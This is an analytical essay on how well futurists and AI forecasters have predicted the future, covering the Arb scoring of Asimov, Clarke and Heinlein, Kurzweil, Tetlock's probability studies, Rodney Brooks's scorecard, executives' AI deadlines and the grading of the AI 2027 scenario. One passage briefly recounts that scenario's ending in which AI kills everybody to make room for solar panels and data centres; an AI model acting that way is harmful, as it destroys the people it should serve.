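Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, gave the favourable answer. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he looked for people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He vaguely remembered the phrase "Big Three" being used for mid-twentieth-century science fiction writers, looked it up, and chose the names he found: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

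He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions. In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. It ignored their fiction. Graders marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the claim was already generally known, a 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend, and a 5 that it was "prescient", with no trend to go by.

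The table shows the share of predictions looking 30 or more years ahead that came true. It leaves out ambiguous predictions, as Karnofsky did.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy and culture | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 58% (14 of 24) |
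| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky rounds these totals up slightly, to about half for Asimov and 35% for Heinlein. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, that a human expedition would be in preparation, and that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people doing business from Bali as easily as from London, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Arb's own report, judges that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

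Asimov and Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on their predictions overall, which is odd. The numbers are small, so this may be chance. But the graders knew how things had turned out, and with "prescient" as the top mark on their scale, they may have called some predictions difficult because they were correct.

Karnofsky's choice of authors may also have been less neutral than he hoped. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of his article suspected that only reasonably good futurists could have become the Big Three, because people stop reading science fiction once its future looks ridiculous. Another pointed out that Asimov was also a well-known futurist, whom television programmes often invited to talk about the future.

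### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

A software engineer checked the predictions of well-known futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list, and found that few had come true. Ray Kurzweil, who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*. Patrick Dixon scored 10% on *Futurewise* (1998), the best result among those whose predictions were definite enough to score. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, was mostly too vague to score.

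Kurzweil's admirers often credit him with 86% accuracy. That figure comes from Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him. Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. An engineer scored the list Diamandis cited and found 7% accuracy.

For contrast, the engineer looked at people who had predicted well. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine computing forecasts right. In the 1990s, Microsoft's executives saw that the web browser could become more important than any operating system. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. The engineer concluded that good predictors know a subject in depth and study their own mistakes, while bad ones apply one big idea to everything.

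This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The engineer admits to choosing the successful predictors from memory, which is the kind of selection Cowen warned about. Those predictors also had easier tasks, since most of Yegge's forecasts covered five to ten years and Caplan mostly bet against people who had made rash claims. Even so, Caplan came within a month of losing his bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020.

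### How the same record can score 13% or 60%

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what each counted. Suppose someone makes 100 predictions, of which 10 come true exactly, 25 come partly true, 25 are too vague to be proved wrong, and 40 are wrong. A strict scorer drops the vague ones and counts the partly true ones as wrong, which gives 10 out of 75, or 13%. A scorer who also drops the partly true ones gets 10 out of 50, or 20%. An admirer who accepts everything that is not plainly wrong gets 60%.

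The engineer scored strictly, and Karnofsky was closer to the middle. If near misses and other ambiguous cases count as failures, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Those scores are still far above Kurzweil's, so leniency about near misses explains only part of the difference. Arb also gave full marks to statements the engineer would have thrown out. One said that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which, like Minsky's "may surpass us", cannot turn out to be false.

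The difficulty of the predictions matters too, because a bold forecaster will miss more often than a cautious one of equal skill. This is a weaker defense of Kurzweil's record than it might be, since his correct predictions tended to be the safe ones. For example, he correctly predicted that many people would have cochlear implants, which were already spreading when he wrote.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who assessed Dreyfus's predictions, organised two larger assessments of Kurzweil's. In both, volunteers graded predictions from a book Kurzweil published in 1999. For the 2009 predictions, favourable grades ("true" or "weakly true") were about as common as unfavourable ones ("false" or "weakly false"). For the 2019 predictions, 52% of the grades were "false", and unfavourable grades outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one. Because both sets of predictions came from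 the same book, this is fairly good evidence that Kurzweil's accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. However, the two assessments used different volunteers, and few volunteers graded the whole 2009 list.

About 12% of the grades volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were "true". The engineer objected that this is a share of votes, and that volunteers could skip any prediction. Averaging the votes on each prediction leaves only 3 of 105 that round to "true". But averaging pulls results at both extremes towards the middle. A prediction that two people call true and a third cannot decide on becomes "weakly true", and only 32 of the 105, or 30%, come out as "false". Kurzweil did badly for 2019 by any of these counts, though how badly depends on the method.

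### One sentence by Heinlein

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this prediction as wrong. A LessWrong reader objected that Heinlein was writing eight years before the first satellite and may not have meant mass travel.

The grader had taken Heinlein to mean travel for ordinary people. The reader then found the passage in a collection of Heinlein's writings, in the middle of a discussion of hospitals for old people on the Moon, which supports the grader's interpretation. Arb's data collector added that just before the passage, a husband tells his wife that when she is old and has a weak heart, she will go to the Moon and like it. The reader conceded that the context changed the meaning considerably, but said Heinlein could still have claimed to mean any space travel.

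The sentence is right on its own but probably wrong in the context of the surrounding page. Neither side was careless, but Heinlein never said how many people had to travel, so the grader had to decide 70 years later what would count as a correct prediction.

The same reader found a mistake in Heinlein's favour. Arb had marked as correct his prediction that a continent-wide "electronic brain" would control all aircraft, apparently because autopilots exist. The data collector agreed that this was too generous and changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader wanted it marked wrong. Another reader asked why Asimov had expected permanent cities in space within ten years of 1990. The passage mentioned no date before the year 3000, so Arb stopped counting it.

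Such corrections hardly change a total based on 60 predictions, but they can greatly change the score for a small category. Heinlein had only one settled prediction that was difficult, purely about technology and tied to a clear date. It was wrong, so he scored 0% in that category, but regrading that one prediction as correct would have raised his score to 100%.

### Half right and nearly certain

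The three novelists attached no probabilities to their predictions. Herman Kahn, the scenario writer from the Hudson Institute, came closer. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate these predictions, and they judged about 45% accurate (Muehlhauser 2017). The experts gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

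That is close to Asimov's and Clarke's results, but Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser rejects the milder reading, that they gave each innovation only a good chance, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they should have put everything on the main list above 83%.

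The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows what this confidence cost them. For each forecast it is:

(f − x)²

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a 90% probability, the 45 hits would have scored 0.01 each and the 55 misses 0.81 each, for an average of 0.45, which is worse than always answering 50%.

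Karnofsky thinks futurists often make interesting predictions that come true 40 to 50% of the time, and then look foolish because they present them with great confidence. This is a fair defence of futurists as a source of possibilities, but it is less help to anyone who has to act on a forecast, since a reader in 1967 could not know which 45 of the 100 predictions to believe.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

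Muehlhauser then looked for a record that would settle the matter but did not find one. He describes the search and its obstacles in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For one about the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

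Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and hardly anyone recorded what a simple method or an ordinary informed person would have predicted at the time. Without that comparison, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Few forecasters had much reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their work. When one group did better than another, researchers could seldom tell why, and it was unclear how far any lesson applied to other kinds of forecasts.

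Muehlhauser paid for a new study of old forecasts, but it had further problems. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

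Karnofsky mentions two other studies, which found overall accuracy of 76% and 37%. Including Kaku's 3%, the results vary so widely that a hit rate is almost meaningless unless one also knows how hard the predictions were.

### Forecasts with probabilities attached

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities in advance, on questions with definite answers. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged which countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had one, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change and which regions would secede. Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a reasonable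 chance of success.

The table gives average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the true average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Predicting no change anywhere | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Both groups beat the simple methods, even though nobody in 1997 could have known the true average rate. On nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. Everyone else gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference.

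This is evidence against the view that nobody can see 25 years ahead, but it is limited. All the successful nuclear forecasts concern just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a placid period of history. They also note that a good record is fragile. Specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but a single war would have reversed the result.

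Muehlhauser found a smaller decline in expert accuracy than he had expected when he checked the figures from Tetlock's earlier work, which people often cite for the claim that accuracy falls towards chance after five years. The experts' stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones was about a fifth lower for the longer forecasts.

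Long horizons also cause mistakes in arithmetic. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should give about 41% for 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later figures by less than a constant risk would imply. A person can make the same mistake about AGI by giving a sensible figure for five years and then barely raising it for 25.

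### What people can build, and what they do with it

Muehlhauser set out his earlier impression of futurists in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thinks that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically possible, and that futurists judge this much better, provided they respect known physics, but expect things too soon. Like everyone else, in his view, they are poor at predicting a technology's social effects or which inventions will sell.

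Arb's data fit part of this. All three novelists were better at predicting what technology could do than at predicting its effects. Together, they were right on 110 of 216 predictions about capability (51%) and 61 of 173 about the economy and culture (35%). Dixon made the same type of mistake when he correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. One of Muehlhauser's readers gave airships as an older example. Inventors flew one in the mid-nineteenth century, long after people first proposed them, but according to the reader, nearly everyone who wrote about how airships would change war and travel was wrong.

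Kurzweil's record and the many failed predictions about space travel give some support to the claim that futurists are too early. The claim that they judge feasibility well is harder to test, because later events can show that a technology is possible but rarely that it is impossible. A 1967 prediction that people would one day hibernate for months, for example, has not been refuted. Muehlhauser instead looks at whether informed opinion is moving towards a technology. He saw opinion on AGI moving towards the views of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and away from those of Dreyfus. This is reasonable evidence, but opinion can move because of fashion, and it would have moved the wrong way for a while during any boom that later failed.

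Another reader complained that scoring predictions leaves out the worst failures, such as not foreseeing home computers or the web. Someone replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. But so many science fiction stories were written that a later search will find a match for almost any invention.

### From past futurists to AI

Karnofsky thinks forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than the novelists' predictions, which he regards as casual guesses. The forecasts he means draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, and their authors had trained themselves to state probabilities. Even if these forecasts are no better than Asimov's, he argues, they are reason enough to take the possibility of advanced AI seriously.

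One LessWrong reader expected official-looking reports to be somewhat worse, because the people who write them try to appear respectable as well as to be right. The engineer objected that attaching a probability to a guess adds nothing. The clearest test case in the older record is *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute. Its 45% accuracy was about the same as that of Asimov's and Clarke's off-the-cuff predictions. The lists differ too much in difficulty to prove that effort is useless, but they show no sign that it helped.

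The novelists' hit rates can't be used as a probability for AGI. Together they scored about 40% on difficult predictions, but those predictions covered many different things, so some could come true while others failed. Forecasts that AGI will arrive by 2030 are all about one event, so a hundred of them will mostly be right or wrong together, and they have no hit rate until the date passes.

Arb studied predictions for 30 years ahead or more, whereas an imminent-AI forecast may look only two or five years ahead, where forecasters have usually done better. But Kurzweil also extended exponential trends, and the engineer blames most of Kurzweil's failures on this. Forecasters who extend METR's measurements have a direct record of what AI systems can do, which Kurzweil lacked for most of his subjects. Their predictions about what companies and governments will do with those systems have less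 support, since the novelists did worst at predictions of that kind.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more worried, above all about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much despite incentives to share their best arguments. Tetlock's older results do not settle which group to trust, because specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders, and nobody yet knows which of these AI is more like.

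## How AI forecasters and their critics have scored since 2018

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2050, but the dates of many shorter-term predictions have passed. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published tables of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Some forecasters who expect AGI soon now grade their own predictions too. To compare the two sides fairly, a grader has to judge each prediction by its original wording and consider how easily it could have failed.

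### Brooks's "no earlier than" dates

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic. In 2018 he predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. By January 2026 he had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, which he had expected in 2025 at the earliest, or of one that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps, which he had expected in 2026 at the earliest.

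He also keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for 18 of them have passed, and by his reckoning none of those has come true.

Most of Brooks's own successes are predictions that something will not happen before a given year, which he marks "NET", for "no earlier than". Such a prediction comes true even if the event happens much later or never. Of the 53 dates in his tables, 42 are of this type, including six he labels "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

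In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from August 2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates arrived. He had predicted that six things would not happen before 2027 or 2028, and he counts all six predictions as correct. He had also predicted that paying customers would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. That prediction failed because one of the two companies in the business was still building new vehicles and the other had paused its flights for two years.

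His predictions about Mars show how lenient the "no earlier than" form is. He gave 2032 as the earliest date for people to use supplies already landed there, and 2036 as the earliest for a permanent colony. He now thinks both dates were "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark the predictions "not wrong" when the dates arrive. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have an almost perfect record but would have given readers no useful information.

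Brooks did better than that because he was answering people who had promised these things sooner. Several of his dates were replies to Elon Musk's plans for SpaceX, and in 2018 a date of 2027 for electric cars contradicted what many enthusiasts believed. His record is good evidence that the promoters' dates were too early, but much weaker evidence that he knew the right dates.

Brooks answers "No and yes" when asked whether he saw large language models coming. He had predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, and that someone had already published papers about it. ChatGPT became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits that he was lucky with the year and did not foresee that it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks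 and symbolic reasoning. A strict grader would object to the word "beyond", because language models are a form of deep learning, as Brooks himself explains in the same review.

He judges some of his other predictions more harshly. He had expected people to be using a conversational agent by 2025 that kept track of long-term context and did not fall into repeated patterns. Chatbots now avoid repeated patterns, but he marks the prediction as too optimistic because they still lack a lasting memory of events. He also admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. That is exponential growth of 38% a year, which he usually tells people not to expect to continue for so long.

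### When a prediction half comes true

Brooks's hardest prediction to grade is about driverless taxis. He wrote that no big American city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, had a service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this". He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category is for cases where the public believes something has arrived but people behind the scenes are still doing part of the work.

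Brooks has good evidence for distinguishing Waymo's service from a fully driverless one. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks adds that the car chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his door, so he does not fully control where his trips start and end. Still, most people in 2018 would have called a taxi with nobody at the wheel driverless.

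In August 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for another prediction, that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote staff but still expects to be right. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. But if the relaxed definition also applies to his 2032 prediction, that prediction was wrong by eight years.

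The definition of "driverless" also affects how his opponents score. If Waymo's cars count as driverless, some of the executives' 18 failures may deserve a better grade, and if they do not, Brooks keeps his success. Graders may choose either definition but must apply it to both sides. A separate category for half-met predictions is honest as long as it is left out of the total. When Brooks counts such predictions as accurate, as he does in the August review, he raises his score by settling a real ambiguity in his own favour.

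### Executives whose deadlines have passed

In 2024 Musk said, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked this "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. That is fair, since by 2025 a chatbot could already recall more facts than anyone alive. But Musk meant smarter overall, and the systems of 2025 still failed at many things that competent people do. Gary Marcus had predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that he and Miles Brundage had set for AI, and Taylor marked him correct.

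In 2025 Musk repeated the claim in a stronger form, saying that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would "for sure" come by the end of 2026. In *AI #196*, his newsletter of 26 November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same issue says that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing, and one such weakness is enough to make Musk's second claim false.

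A forecaster who says "probably" will sometimes be wrong, so one miss is weak evidence about their accuracy. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. collected 43 of Musk's predictions whose deadlines had passed and found that seven, or 16%, had come true on time. Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date by which he has a 50% chance of being right. If he had managed that, and the predictions were independent, the chance of seven or fewer successes would be less than one in 200,000. They are not fully independent, because 17 concern cars and one delay can make several of them fail. Journalists may also report his failures more often than his successes. Even so, the gap between 16% and 50% is too wide to be explained by bad luck. Only one of the 43 predictions was about AI, so the study is better evidence about Musk than about AI forecasts.

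Musk's plans for Tesla's taxis are a small example of the habit. According to Brooks, the company began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. In October Musk said the fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year. By November he was promising to double the fleet to about 60.

Dario Amodei made his best-known prediction in March 2025: "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant the industry's, he was clearly wrong by September 2025, the later deadline. Taylor calls the claim false in the relevant sense and rejects the number of lines as a measure, since a program can write many lines without doing most of the work.

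Amodei's forecast was closer at his own company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, who said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's published figure for May was lower, at more than 80% of the code it adopted, though the two statements may count different things. On the published figure, Anthropic was somewhere near 90% fourteen months after Amodei spoke. He was right about the direction, but the change took at least twice as long as the six months he had allowed at most, at least at this one unusually keen company.

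Amodei has made other predictions that can soon be checked. In January 2026 he said that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. Anthropic has also forecast that "powerful AI" will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a more precise version of that forecast about a 6% chance. It also gives Anthropic some credit for predicting at all, which is deserved because a forecast with a date and a standard can be publicly shown to be wrong.

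Taylor finds that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. She warns that her sample is biased, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future. Some of the predictions were also wrong by only a short time. One person gave a 60% chance that during 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. No OpenAI model did, but if the proof holds up, another company's model helped to solve one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, less than a year after the deadline.

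### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which in 2025 sells assistants that can order a meal but often bungle the job, while its better systems start to help programmers. During 2027 its systems take over programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence within the year. The scenario has two endings. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, drawing on an article in *The Guardian*, recounts the one in which AI kills everybody by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

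Kokotajlo had some standing to try, because he had written a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author of the newer scenario says that Kokotajlo got nearly all of the earlier one right. He expected the United States to restrict chip sales to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. A colleague is not a neutral judge, but these errors are specific enough to check.

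In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and accepted that particular details might be unlikely. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but by publication the team's rough median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2028. It is therefore a little unfair to treat 2027 as their prediction, although the title suggests that reading.

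In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If the scenario allowed two months for a change that took four, the pace was 50%. The overall figure was about 65%, which the group raised to about 75% in July 2026.

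The results varied widely by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems repair faults in real software, the authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They also thought AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed. They told a reader that part of the shortfall arose because they had set the starting estimate too high, having written the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

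The disappointing SWE-bench score is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% of which had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the test's 500 problems, or 16%, so a system that had not seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%, just below the predicted 85%.

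The result also depends on how they average the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. To their credit, they preferred the less flattering method of averaging within each subject first, which gives between 58% and 66%, because they did not want computing power to dominate. Their published graph of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the curve on the graph and 104% as fast as the curve their model implied.

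The scenario was published about 21 months before the start of 2027, when its takeoff, or period of rapid improvement, begins, and 33 months before the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they put the takeoff somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

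But this scoring method is very lenient, because it assumes that the forecast has the path right and can be wrong only about the speed. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion in ten years. It took forty, which this method would score as a pace of 25% rather than a failure. Musk's promises about Tesla would also earn partial credit. Brooks's predictions would earn no extra credit for coming true late, because they do not describe a path. The method is reasonable for adjusting a forecast that is still running, but the 65% is not the share of predictions that came true.

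### The argument over the model

The scenario's dates came from a mathematical model. The fullest criticism of that model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. The main dispute is over the shape of the growth curve. METR's trend is exponential, with a constant doubling time, but the scenario's model gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

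This assumption can decide the answer almost by itself. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings can never exceed:

6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

Under this model, AI systems would be able to do tasks of unlimited length within five years, whether they start from tasks of one minute or one hour. The forecaster's choice of curve therefore practically determines the date, and the current ability of AI systems hardly affects it.

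titotal considered the arguments for the curve unsound and worried about people who make major life decisions on the strength of such models. Lifland released a revised version in June 2025, but titotal wrote that most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic reply, accepts much of the criticism. Its writer had already set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* is more defensive of the model and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit between every graph and past data.

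Later events do not settle this. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, which fits a superexponential curve but also a one-time increase in the growth rate when companies introduced reasoning models. Even if the predicted date proved correct, that would not show that the model was sound, since people can reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their dates in both directions. By January 2026 they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. A month later Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and in November he wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently come in 2027 after all. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but a forecast that moves by several years within one year cannot have rested on very firm evidence at any point.

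The scenario also had the leading company reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, which is above the scenario's figure. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a little over half of what the scenario depicted.

### What panels of forecasters expected

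Surveys and tournaments show what informed people expected better than bold individual predictions do. The longest record comes from Katja Grace's group AI Impacts, which asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and repeated the survey in 2022. Alexander graded the forecasts from both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

The first panel's forecasts looked good. Of the milestones that could be judged by then, its median dates were too early for six and too late for six. It correctly named 2023 as the year AI would write a good history essay for a high school class. The second panel's forecasts looked much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than its median dates and none arrived later. ChatGPT reached five of the nine three months after the survey, although the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years. The panel also predicted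 that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

Alexander suspects that the first panel was partly lucky. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later. If forecasters had always put milestones the same number of years away, the dates would have moved six years. People who always call a moderately hard task "about six years off" will look accurate if it happens six years after they say so, but not if it happens the next month. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. In 2016 the median date was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for the automation of every occupation.

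The first panel's good record has not lasted. Its median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066, and the second panel's was 2037. If the proof that Mowshowitz reports is sound, those dates were about forty and eleven years too late. The first panel, in 2016, was too optimistic about folding laundry, which it expected a machine to do as well as the best people by the middle of 2021. AI had not done so by 2023, and Brooks's description of robot hands in January 2026 gives no reason to think it has since.

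In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, to run a different test. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. On average, the forecasts neither overestimated nor underestimated progress, because forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

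They were not very accurate either, even with prize money on offer. On a scale where treating every outcome in the range as equally likely scores zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for forecasts across Metaculus as a whole. Prieto warns that some questions had little to do with AI. One measure of computing power was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so a wrong forecast there is weak evidence that people misunderstood AI progress.

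In a newer review of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2030. The survey gave its respondents the starting figures.

| | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
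| Security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, but the scores had less far to rise than the table suggests, because a new OpenAI model, o3, raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72% around the time of the survey. The respondents badly underestimated revenue, partly because the figure they started from was out of date. They also expected the public to worry about technology more than three times as much as it did.

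People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later, so one year of good forecasting cannot show which side is right about AGI. One possible reason, suggested in Epoch's review, is that two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about how much those scores matter. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ in roughly this way.

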